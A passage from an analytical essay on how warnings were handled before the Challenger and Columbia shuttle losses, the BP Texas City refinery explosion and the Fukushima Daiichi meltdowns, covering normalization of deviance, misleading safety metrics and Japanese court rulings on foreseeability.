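At about 11.30 p.m., after the conference, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. NASA's written launch criteria set an advisory limit for weather in the recovery area but no limit for the temperature of the joint. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the argument with Thiokol was a matter for his own level, which had settled it. At 5 a.m. he briefly described the argument to Marshall's director, William Lucas, who did not pass this on because he was outside the chain of launch decisions.

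Four officials testified that they did not know of Thiokol's objection before the launch: Aldrich; Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA headquarters; Richard Smith, who directed the Kennedy Space Center; and James Thomas, the launch director. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas had not known about the launch constraint or its waivers either. The Commission learned of the conference from McDonald, according to the Online Ethics Center.

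Thomas said that with this information he would not have launched below 53°F, but he said it after seven people had died, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done in January. Lovingood's advice to alert Aldrich is better evidence that the dispute deserved escalation, because he gave it several hours before the decision.

### Misconduct, bad engineering or habit

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on communication. It thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts, and it criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the centre, puts the verdict more harshly, saying that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent "a predictable accident". The House Committee on Science and Technology, which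 held its own inquiry in 1986, concluded instead that information about the joint had reached every level of management and that the main cause was years of poor technical decisions. The August 1985 briefing supports the committee's view, while the telephone call about parachutes supports the Commission's.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade in the archives for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She set out to test whether the managers had committed misconduct, using broken rules as the sign of it. According to a review quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she ended up challenging some of the conclusions she had meant to confirm. NASA's rules allowed many of the apparent violations, including the waivers.

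Vaughan instead found a process she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers get an unexpected result, analyse it and find grounds to accept it. After the next flight lands safely, the result becomes normal, and they compare the next, larger deviation with it. Feynman had described much the same thing to the Commission as "a kind of Russian roulette".

Vaughan also explained why the warnings had so little effect. Some were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with it. Others were weak, because their meaning was ambiguous, or routine, because they came so often that they no longer caused alarm. She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of work, reporting rules and the habit of summarising can keep people ignorant without anyone hiding anything.

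The flight record fits this description well. After the cold launch of January 1985, six flights in a row had no field joint damage, but nozzle joints had damage on eight of the nine flights that year. Aldrich's evidence to the Rogers Commission illustrates structural secrecy. Marshall did not class erosion as an anomaly, so his office received no anomaly reports about it. The August briefing and the budget for new booster casings to test an improved joint both went directly from Marshall to headquarters.

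Vaughan's account works less well for the ring that lost 0.171 inches in April 1985. The loss exceeded a limit that the engineers had calculated beforehand, and Mulloy admitted that they "certainly did not understand" it. Marshall blamed a weak leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the rings to see whether they held, and doubled the test pressure for the nozzle joints. NASA and Thiokol knew that higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and that hot gas reached the rings through such holes. Normalization explains how experienced people could accept this, but they had the measurement that should have stopped them. The account also works less well for a contractor's advice not to launch, which was not a routine signal.

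### What the flight record showed about cold

On the evening of the conference, the managers compared the temperatures of the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage, which changed the comparison. The counts below come from the Commission's list of flights and leave out the fourth flight, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

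| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights inspected | Damage to a field joint | Damage to a field or nozzle joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 | 10 |

If cold had no effect on the field joints, all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage only about once in 250 times. Those four flights all came after Marshall raised the leak-check pressure for field joints in early 1984, which could also have contributed to the damage. But among the 15 flights after that change, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the 11 warm ones did, which would happen by chance about once in 90 times.

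The last column of the table, which includes nozzle joints, is much less striking. More than half of the warm flights also had damage, and chance alone would put all four cold flights among the damaged ones about one time in nine. Anyone who plots only the field joints today knows that a field joint destroyed Challenger, but the choice does not depend entirely on hindsight. In July 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the field joint to have "the number one priority", arguing that its second ring was less reliable.

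In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from earlier flights to estimate the danger at 31°F, the temperature of the joint at Challenger's launch. They put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 per cent or more, against about 2 per cent at 60°F. They had to extrapolate to 22 degrees below any previous flight, and they knew which part had failed. The estimate still supports the engineers, since few people would accept an extra risk of one in nine to avoid a short delay. At 13 per cent, though, the launch would have succeeded about seven times in eight, and hardly anyone would then have heard of Boisjoly. NASA had shown little interest in such calculations. Will Willoughby, its former head of reliability, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that "statistics don't count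 for anything."

Edward Tufte, who writes about statistical graphics, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the Challenger engineers had reached the right conclusion but displayed the evidence badly. None of their charts plotted damage against temperature for every flight, and he thought such a chart would have stopped the launch. Michael Friendly, quoted on the web page *Challenger*, called the episode perhaps "the most poignant missed opportunity in the history of statistical graphics".

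Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte had misunderstood the argument. They said the engineers had reasoned more from how cold rubber behaves than from a correlation. They also objected that Tufte's chart merged different kinds of damage into one score and compared the O-ring temperatures of past flights with a forecast air temperature. They added that the engineers did not have O-ring temperatures that evening for all the earlier flights.

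Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the timetable supports him. The engineers had about six hours between hearing the forecast and presenting their case, and O-ring temperatures had to be calculated. Tufte's criticism applies more fairly to the year before the launch. In January 1985 Mulloy had asked for a summary of "all incidents of O-ring erosion". A list of incidents leaves out flights without erosion, so the summary lacked the crucial comparison from the start. NASA and Thiokol had a year to add those flights, but the Rogers Commission found that neither did.

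### The history of the foam

The shuttle's external fuel tank was coated with insulating foam to keep ice from forming on it. NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, because the tiles and panels that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry were fragile. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that workers had to replace more than 300. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) documents foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures exist. As one shuttle after another landed safely, NASA came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

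Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a foam block where struts joined the shuttle to the tank. The ramp shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, including Columbia's last. After the first known loss, in 1983, NASA repaired the shuttle's tiles and closed the matter without correcting the cause. After another in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that foam loss was not a safety issue.

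In October 2002, two shuttle flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same ramp left a dent three inches deep in the insulation on a booster fitting. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the event as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. NASA had classed every earlier bipod foam loss it knew of this way. This time, managers at a meeting chaired by the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, asked for a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board connected the decision to pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station on time.

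NASA knew of four bipod foam losses before Columbia's final launch, and none had caused serious harm, but four cases are too few to be reassuring. Even if each loss had a one-in-four chance of destroying a shuttle, all four would have ended harmlessly about a third of the time.

The Board itself nearly misread the same figures. Because five of the seven losses were on Columbia, it considered faulting NASA for missing the trend. It then noticed that Columbia had carried a suitable camera more often than the other shuttles, and concluded that the pattern probably arose because Columbia's losses were more likely to be photographed. The cameras may not explain the whole pattern. By the Board's figures, Columbia lost foam from the ramp on five of 26 photographed flights and the other shuttles on two of 47, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 20. But a suggestive pattern in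 seven events, two of which NASA discovered only after the accident, is a poor basis for blaming NASA.

### Three requests for pictures

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. The next day, photo analysts saw on the launch films that a large piece of foam had hit the left wing. They e-mailed clips and a first report to NASA and its contractors, according to Spaceflight Now. The films did not show what the foam had done to the wing, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three separate requests for these photographs.

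| Date | Who asked | Who received the request | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy | Hale contacted the military on 22 January, but Linda Ham cancelled the request |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at a contractor | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston | Austin asked the military what it could do, and Ham cancelled this inquiry too |
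| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, an engineering manager in Houston | Rocha learned that managers did not want pictures |

Ham, who chaired the team that managed the mission, asked other managers whether anybody had a formal requirement for pictures and found nobody who did. She did not ask the engineers assessing the damage, whose concern had prompted two of the three requests. Rocha wrote an angry e-mail in protest but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

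The Board also counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. One was an offer from the government's mapping and imagery agency to take pictures. The Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that bureaucracy had prevented NASA from accepting it, as Furniss reported for Flightglobal.

As with Challenger, the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers. Their managers wanted evidence of serious damage before requesting pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to find out whether the damage was serious. Without pictures, the engineers used a computer model that NASA had tested on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit Columbia. They presented uncertain results on 24 January, and the managers took the results to mean that the crew was safe.

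### What a cheap check was worth

Columbia's managers had a weaker warning than Challenger's. No contractor had told them that the shuttle was unsafe, and the damage team's own analysis suggested that it would probably survive. But they could have reduced the uncertainty by turning the shuttle so that a camera could see the wing, which would have taken only some of the time planned for experiments.

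The value of taking pictures to check for damage depends on how likely serious damage is, how likely knowing about it is to help, and how much is at stake. If a manager put the chance of fatal damage at one in 50 and the chance of a successful rescue at one in two, the pictures would offer a one-in-100 chance of saving seven people, which is worth some hours of work. But if nothing could help the crew, the pictures would have no value to them, even if damage were almost certain.

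Ham had told the mission team on 21 January that she believed little could be done, and her decision was consistent with that belief, but nobody had tested it. After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had discovered the hole early in the flight. NASA was already preparing another shuttle, Atlantis, for a March launch. If crews had worked around the clock, Atlantis could have launched by about 10 February without skipping any tests. By resting and saving supplies, Columbia's astronauts could have lived until about 15 February, when they would have run out of the canisters that cleaned their air. Once Atlantis arrived, they could have crossed to it in spacesuits.

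The Board called this rescue challenging but feasible. The alternative, which it considered much riskier, was for astronauts to fill the hole with spare metal and a bag of water that would freeze. The rescue depended on everything going right, and a second crew would have launched with a tank that might also shed foam. Before the Board finished its work, Gehman had said only that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. Military pictures might also have been unclear, although an astronaut could have gone outside to look at the wing. These doubts make the check less valuable, but it is still far from worthless.

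### The four questions

Damage of the kind that destroyed each shuttle was common. Seven of the 23 earlier flights with boosters available for inspection had damage to a field joint, and nearly every flight lost some foam. A senior official could also have pointed to many other parts whose failure would kill a crew. NASA kept a list of them, but it presented a method for ranking the listed failures only in 1987, to the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, which called the method a significant step forward. The warnings that came closer to each accident were more unusual. They included Thiokol's advice not to launch Challenger and three requests in five days for military pictures of Columbia.

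Before Challenger's launch, the evidence showed that cold increased the danger but not by how much. The engineers had a physical explanation, a laboratory test and a bad result from the coldest earlier flight. Columbia's engineers knew roughly how large the foam was and where it had struck, but not what damage it had done. In July 2003 the Board's investigators fired a similar piece at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. The managers could not have known that result in January, although NASA could have run the test at any time in the previous twenty years.

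For a single flight, checking the engineers' concerns would have caused little disruption in either case. NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch on 27 January because of wind, so another day's delay for cold would not have been unusual. Mulloy was worried about a permanent rule that might stop launches until spring. That was a reasonable concern, since a threshold applies to every later case as well. But Thiokol had set its 53°F limit at the coldest temperature at which NASA had flown, so the limit would necessarily have allowed all 24 earlier flights, including several in winter, and caused no false alarms up to then. Photographing Columbia did not require a new rule or a launch delay.

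The warning about Challenger stopped with Reinartz and Mulloy, who told their superiors about problems that broke a written limit and settled the rest themselves. Aldrich and Moore cannot fairly be blamed for what happened in a conference they did not know about. But headquarters can be held responsible for a system that required managers to report a threat to the parachutes but not a threat to the crew, especially after the August 1985 briefing.

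The warning about Columbia got further. Ham had the authority to obtain the pictures but cancelled the requests. Late in the flight, William Readdy, the head of space flight at headquarters, learned of the military's offer of help and accepted it only on condition that it did not interfere with other work, and no pictures resulted. In *History As Cause* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board applied Vaughan's phrase, "the normalization of deviance", to both losses. By 2003, however, NASA's managers had the Rogers Commission's findings, and Vaughan's book had been in print for seven years, so they had much less excuse than Mulloy for asking engineers to prove that a shuttle was in danger.

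## Texas City: safety figures that hid the danger from the board

Auditors and consultants had repeatedly found BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, in poor condition. Unlike Columbia's managers, who turned down pictures that could have shown them the damage, BP's refining executives in London had seen many of these findings. But they judged safety mainly by how often workers got hurt, and by that measure the refinery was improving until an explosion killed 15 people there on 23 March 2005.

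The explosion happened while operators were restarting a unit that made components for petrol. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet and showed the level falling as the tower filled, and a separate alarm failed. Liquid spilled over the top, forced open the relief valves and rushed into a blowdown drum, a vessel for waste liquid and gas with a stack open to the air. The liquid then shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum. Another 180 people were injured, and losses exceeded $1.5 billion, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

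### Earlier trouble with the tower and the stack

In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups. In nearly half of them it stayed there for over an hour. BP had a computer program for recording when equipment ran outside its limits, but nobody had activated its reporting feature or given it an upper limit for this tower.

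The stack had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Two involved fires, and six released vapour near the ground that could have exploded. Three of the eight do not appear in any BP database, and staff reported the other five as environmental releases. The refinery investigated only two as safety incidents. (The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also gives the number of investigations as three in one chapter and none in its summary.)

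Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, had a safety standard that banned new stacks of this kind and required refineries to replace old ones when they made major modifications. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe but withdrew the citation in a settlement. Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment in 1997. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting them to a flare, which burns off vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. After the explosion, BP managers said the standard did not apply to like-for-like replacements, but it contained no such exemption.

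### Warnings about the whole refinery

Other warnings concerned the general state of the site, and several of them went a long way up.

| Date | Warning | Senior people who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A study found over 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and feared "a major site incident" | Executives in London |
| September 2003 | Auditors called the condition of the plant "poor" | The site's director, and BP's internal auditors in London |
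| September 2004 | A presentation on process safety put the refinery in the high-risk category | A meeting of BP's refining leaders |
| January 2005 | Consultants reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | Two refining vice-presidents, in February |

The January report came from the Telos Group, which surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Workers said managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about disasters. Three people had died at the refinery in 2004, one in a fall and two from burns when hot water and steam escaped from a pipe.

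Much of the argument between the refinery and London was about money. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 per cent. The head of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to it. In late 2004 refining executives asked for another 25 per cent cut, this time in capital spending, and the refinery's manager won back less than half of it. The executives had some reason to think Texas City could spend less, because Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries, had found that it spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. But a large part of the recent increase in maintenance spending had gone on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns.

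The most quotable warning came on 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, when the refinery's safety plan predicted that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The refinery had lost 23 workers in 30 years. If deaths occurred one at a time at that average rate, the chance of at least one in any 18 months would be about two in three. The prediction should have alarmed its readers, but it was in line with the refinery's record and did not foretell an explosion.

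### Why a falling injury rate was no comfort

Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. The two need different precautions, since a handrail prevents falls but doesn't fix a faulty gauge on a tower.

BP's main safety figure was the number of recordable injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, and it counted a death the same as any other injury. On a site with 1,800 workers, one injury raises this rate by about 0.06. A cloud of flammable vapour that drifts away without igniting does not change the rate.

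Safety specialists also distinguish lagging indicators, which count things that have gone wrong, from leading indicators, which show whether precautions are in place. Both kinds exist for personal and process safety, and BP had figures of all four types.

| | Lagging indicator | Leading indicator |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal safety** | Injury rate: "best ever" in July 2004 | Observations of how people worked: 48,000 in 2004 |
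| **Process safety** | Losses of containment (leaks and spills): up from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 | Process safety actions completed on time: down from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004 |

The table suggests that watching the wrong hazard was a larger mistake for BP than relying on lagging indicators, a common criticism, because even a lagging count of leaks would have shown the trouble. The vice-president responsible for safety in BP's refining business told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held off because the injury rate had improved.

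### What reached the chief executive and the board

BP's policy required each refinery's head to send the group's chief executive a yearly safety report. In practice, the refining vice-president's staff received the reports and combined them. Managers of the wider refining and marketing business then summarised them again for the chief executive, and a committee of the board received another compilation. The summary for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety and left out Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths. Directors could not have learned of the deaths from the formal reports, though they may have heard about them in some other way.

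Combining figures can hide a bad refinery even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose four refineries complete 95 per cent of their safety actions on time and a fifth completes 63 per cent. The average is almost 89 per cent, which looks close enough to a target of 90. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that formal reports to the head of refining and marketing combined figures in this way and left out those for individual refineries.

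The directors did receive some information on process safety. Reports to the board's committee from 1999 to 2005 described risks to the integrity of BP's plants and what managers proposed to do about them. But the Baker Panel found "a substantial gulf" between how well BP's process safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked.

### Pay and reporting lines

Andrew Hopkins, who had criticised Esso's reporting system after the Longford explosion, wrote a book on Texas City, *Failure to Learn* (2008). He argued that BP's pay arrangements and decentralised structure drew managers' attention away from major accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had used his earlier work to argue, similarly, that a company's culture follows from what its top managers attend to, measure and pay for.

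Cost targets determined half of the refinery's bonus and safety only a tenth, and in 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. The refinery's process safety manager said that staff had completed fewer process safety actions on time since 2003, when BP stopped counting timely completion toward the bonus. The timing fits Hopkins's argument but does not prove that the bonus change caused the decline. BP still raised the site's bonuses after the three deaths in 2004.

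A bonus for low injury figures also rewards people for not reporting injuries. One risk listed in the 2005 safety plan was that staff were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences". A BP team investigating a $30 million fire at the refinery in March 2004 had already written that "bad news is not encouraged".

BP's structure weakened the specialists who might have objected. Amoco had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice-president, but BP broke it up after the merger and left most of the work to individual refineries. An engineer who was worried about a stack then had to persuade local managers who were under pressure to cut spending.

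### What the inquiries concluded

EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that BP's own investigators named employees' failure to follow procedures as a critical factor. That failure does little to explain why the explosion happened on that day, because operators had also let the level run above the gauge's range in most earlier start-ups.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed failings "at all levels of the BP Corporation". It found that cost-cutting by group executives had made the refinery less safe, and that the board of directors had not effectively overseen the prevention of major accidents. No director was responsible for that oversight. In March 2007, the agency recommended that BP appoint a director with expertise in process safety, improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators. By 2025 it had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations to BP and others, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary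 of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

BP set up the Baker Panel at the agency's request to examine all five of its American refineries, without assigning blame for the explosion. The panel could not tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety work. This does not contradict the other inquiry, which examined the effect of the cuts. The panel recommended leading and lagging indicators of process safety for everyone from refinery managers to the board, and an independent monitor to report to the directors every year for at least five years.

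The panel began its criticism of John Browne, BP's chief executive, with "In hindsight" (MarketWatch, 2007). Browne was known for his leadership on environmental issues, and the panel thought that similar commitment to process safety would probably have made the refineries safer. This is plausible, but more commitment from a chief executive would probably improve almost any neglected area. The panel also measured BP against "excellence", a standard that few boards would meet.

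### Was the danger visible without hindsight?

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed over 30,000 documents and interviewed 370 people. With that much material, investigators could find alarming sentences about any large refinery. Texas City had 29 oil-processing units, and no finding in the process safety audits of 2001 and 2004 named the unit that exploded. In 2004, a director trying to guess where the next disaster would happen would probably have guessed wrong.

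He did not need to guess, though, because the board was deciding how much to spend on repairs and which figures to ask for, and the warnings relevant to those decisions concerned the whole site. Study teams, auditors and maintenance staff had separately reported the same worn equipment and overdue work, so Dekker's objection to investigators grouping unrelated remarks under a label of their own does not apply here. Within five months of the explosion, equipment failures in two other units caused a $30 million fire and another $2 million of damage, which suggests that the warnings about the whole site were sound.

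The criticism of injury rates also predates the explosion. In 2004, three BP engineers published an article on the lessons of three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. They wrote that days lost to injury were a poor guide to process safety and that companies should measure major hazards separately. One of them was Texas City's process safety manager. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's senior leaders knew little about these lessons.

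In the executives' defence, the Baker Panel noted that other companies used injury rates in the same way. OSHA similarly concentrated its inspections on workplaces with many injuries. An experienced observer from another oil company might therefore have found BP's figures reassuring in 2004.

### Did other refineries have similar files?

If many refineries had equally bad audits and never exploded, the audits at Texas City were weaker evidence of danger than they now seem. Some evidence supports this objection. The Baker Panel found complacency and tolerance of serious departures from safe practice at all five of BP's American refineries, but only Texas City had a disaster on that scale. In December 2005 operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled a tower during a start-up after a new gauge failed. Flames shot out of two furnaces, but the accident was less severe than the Texas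 City explosion.

Toledo, another of the five, later had a fatal naphtha release, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects with Texas City. One accident so many years later is weak evidence of how dangerous Toledo was in 2005.

Other evidence suggests that Texas City stood out. By August 2004 it accounted for over 90 per cent of the year's process safety losses in BP's refining business, and for 45 per cent over five years. It was BP's largest refinery, which explains part of that share. In Solomon's figures for 2004, it ranked last of 29 Gulf Coast refineries, and 79th of 82 nationally, for the time its equipment was available to run. This measures reliability rather than safety, but worn equipment and postponed repairs affect both.

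Neither inquiry compared BP's files with those of other companies. Such a comparison would take refineries that had similar audits and leak counts in, say, 2002, and count how many later had a major explosion. Most probably did not, because such explosions are rare even at bad refineries. But a board can have reason to act even when an explosion is unlikely. If an explosion would cost $1.5 billion, even a 1 per cent chance each year means an expected loss of $15 million a year, not counting the deaths.

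### The four questions

There were far too many leak warnings for directors to examine each one, but they could have followed the total. If leaks occurred independently and at a steady rate, two yearly counts of this size would seldom differ by more than about 60. BP's count rose by 208 between 2002 and 2004. A director could have asked about the increase, though better reporting may explain some of it.

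The evidence before March 2005 showed that the refinery was in bad repair, with overdue safety work and frequent leaks, but not that this tower would overflow. People at the refinery, however, had already reported before the start-up that the tower's gauge was faulty.

The 2002 study recommended $235 million of extra maintenance spending, about as much as a year of the refinery's process safety losses, which had reached $136 million by August 2004. Most of the money was for tanks, docks and other infrastructure, so it might not have fixed the gauge. Delaying the start-up to repair the gauge, or putting the trailers somewhere else, would have cost far less.

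Refining executives received many of the warnings but gave more weight to the injury rate. The chief executive and the board received summaries that left out the worst news. The reporting policy required injury figures but no specific measures of process safety. Senior managers were responsible for that policy, and the directors could have asked for different figures. In its 2003 report on Grangemouth, the British safety regulator had advised company directors to monitor the risk of major accidents themselves.

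## Fukushima: one tsunami estimate, opposite court judgments

BP's directors received summaries that left out the worst news from Texas City, but an alarming tsunami estimate did reach senior executives at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). In 2008 engineers working for the company calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where four of the six reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO asked an engineering society to study the question. The society had not finished when a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site on 11 March 2011. The flood knocked out the power for cooling, and the cores of three reactors melted.

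The main dispute is therefore about whether the estimate was credible enough to oblige the executives to act. Japanese courts have given opposite answers.

### The assessment of 2002

After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the Japanese government set up the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, partly because researchers' knowledge had not reached the public. In July 2002, its seismologists published an assessment of the Japan Trench, where one plate slides under another off the Pacific coast. The Tokyo High Court reviewed the assessment in its June 2025 judgment, which is available from the Courts of Japan.

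The seismologists counted three large tsunami earthquakes along the trench in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, none of them off Fukushima. But they thought the plates met similarly along the whole trench, so they treated it as one zone in which an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere. Three events in 400 years imply a 20 per cent chance of another within 30 years. They put the chance at 6 per cent for any one stretch of about 200 kilometres, such as the one off Fukushima.

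People had doubts about the assessment at the time. Disaster officials in the Cabinet Office would have preferred not to publish it because they thought the evidence too thin to justify heavy spending, but they settled for a caution in the preface. In March 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence in the location and probability as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. Neither the government's disaster council nor Fukushima prefecture used the assessment for the sea off Fukushima in their plans. However, six earthquake specialists surveyed in 2004 gave an average weight of 60 per cent to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench.

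TEPCO relied instead on a method for calculating tsunami heights that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published in February 2002. The method placed no earthquake near the trench off Fukushima. Seventeen of the 29 members of the committee behind it worked for power companies or related firms. Under this method, the plant had to withstand a tsunami of 5.7 metres.

In August 2002 the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate what the new assessment would mean for Fukushima Daiichi. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, then agreed to ask one of the seismologists how the panel had reached its view. TEPCO later told the regulator it would deal with the assessment in long-term research on probabilities. The regulator did not object, and TEPCO did not commission the calculation for more than five years.

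### Who saw the estimate

In 2006 the regulator told power companies to recheck their plants under new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO's civil engineers concluded that they would have to use the 2002 assessment, and in January 2008 they commissioned a calculation from TEPCO Design, an engineering firm in the same group. The firm modelled the fault that had caused the 1896 earthquake as if it lay in the position most dangerous for the plant. In the model, the water reached 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site, but only 9.3 metres in front of units 1 to 4. It flowed in from the side and flooded the ground where those units stood to a depth of up to 5.7 metres.

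| Date | Who heard | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2008 | Tsunehisa Katsumata, the president, and other senior executives | A preliminary figure of 7.7 metres or more |
| 10 June 2008 | Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division | 15.7 metres, in a meeting of over an hour and a half |
| Early August 2008 | Ichiro Takekuro, head of the nuclear division | A high estimate, and the plan to have it studied |
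| 11 February 2009 | Katsumata, by then chairman, Takekuro, and Masataka Shimizu, the new president | A remark that some people thought about 14 metres possible |

The figure surprised everyone at the June meeting. The engineers told Muto that they could not ignore the assessment, and that keeping the water out with a wall alone would require one about 10 metres high. They also said that the assessment gave no clear grounds for its conclusion. On 31 July Muto decided that the company would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter, and would then build whatever defences the Society's answer required. The engineers expected this to take about three years.

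The head of the department that managed TEPCO's nuclear facilities made the remark in February 2009. He said the company had to decide which tsunami to assume. Nobody asked him who expected 14 metres, or why.

The High Court found no sign that anyone had felt the danger was pressing. TEPCO's engineers testified that they had wanted to use the assessment mainly because an expert who strongly supported it would be reviewing their work for the regulator. TEPCO explained its plan to other power companies and several academics, who accepted it. But in December 2008 one of the academics said TEPCO would need positive evidence to disregard the assessment, and advised it to look for deposits left by past tsunamis.

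### The judgments

| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Commission of the Diet, Japan's parliament | Accident foreseeable and preventable |
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal trial | Three executives acquitted |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court, evacuees against the state | State not liable |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders against directors | Four directors to pay 13.3 trillion yen |
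| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals upheld |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal appeal | Two acquittals final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders' suit | Award overturned |

The Diet commission called the accident a man-made disaster that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami above the level of the site could cut off all power. That finding is solid, and the High Court also accepted that even a wave slightly above 10 metres could have done this. But the finding is about the effects of a flood, and the dispute in court was mostly about how likely a flood had seemed.

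Public prosecutors declined to charge anyone, so state-appointed lawyers prosecuted Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto for negligence. World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* reports that the case concerned 44 deaths, mainly of sick and elderly people evacuated from a hospital, and 13 injuries from explosions at the plant. Katsumata died in October 2024, before the final ruling.

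The lawyers argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant until it had a sea wall, not that it could have finished one in time. The courts replied that the danger an executive must be able to foresee depends on the action he is expected to take. Stopping a plant that supplies a large share of a region's electricity requires strong evidence, and in the courts' view the 2002 assessment did not show a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 metres. The law professor Masahide Maeda defends this approach in a commentary on the Supreme Court's decision (前田 (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*), arguing that a vague sense of danger is not enough for criminal negligence.

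The shareholders sued on TEPCO's behalf to make its former directors repay the company's losses from the accident. The Tokyo District Court held that the assessment was scientifically reliable and that the directors therefore had to take measures against a tsunami, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It ordered Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto to pay 1.6 trillion yen for decommissioning, 7.1 trillion for compensation and 4.6 trillion for decontamination. It did not hold a fifth director liable because his failure began in July 2010, and any order he gave after that might have come too late.

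The High Court reversed this in June 2025, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the shareholders' case since.

### Where the courts parted

The standard of proof could explain the difference between the acquittals and the award, because a criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. It does not explain the conflict between the two civil judgments, which applied the same standard to largely the same facts.

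The High Court agreed with the shareholders that they had to show only that a tsunami rising above the 10-metre ground was foreseeable, not an earthquake as large as the one in 2011. But it disagreed with the District Court about what the directors would then have had to do. It reasoned that if the danger was concrete enough to require immediate building work, TEPCO could not have kept the reactors running during the work, so the only adequate order would have been to shut the plant. The directors would then have needed evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown even to people who worried more about the electricity supply than about an accident. In the court's view, an assessment rated C for confidence was not strong enough.

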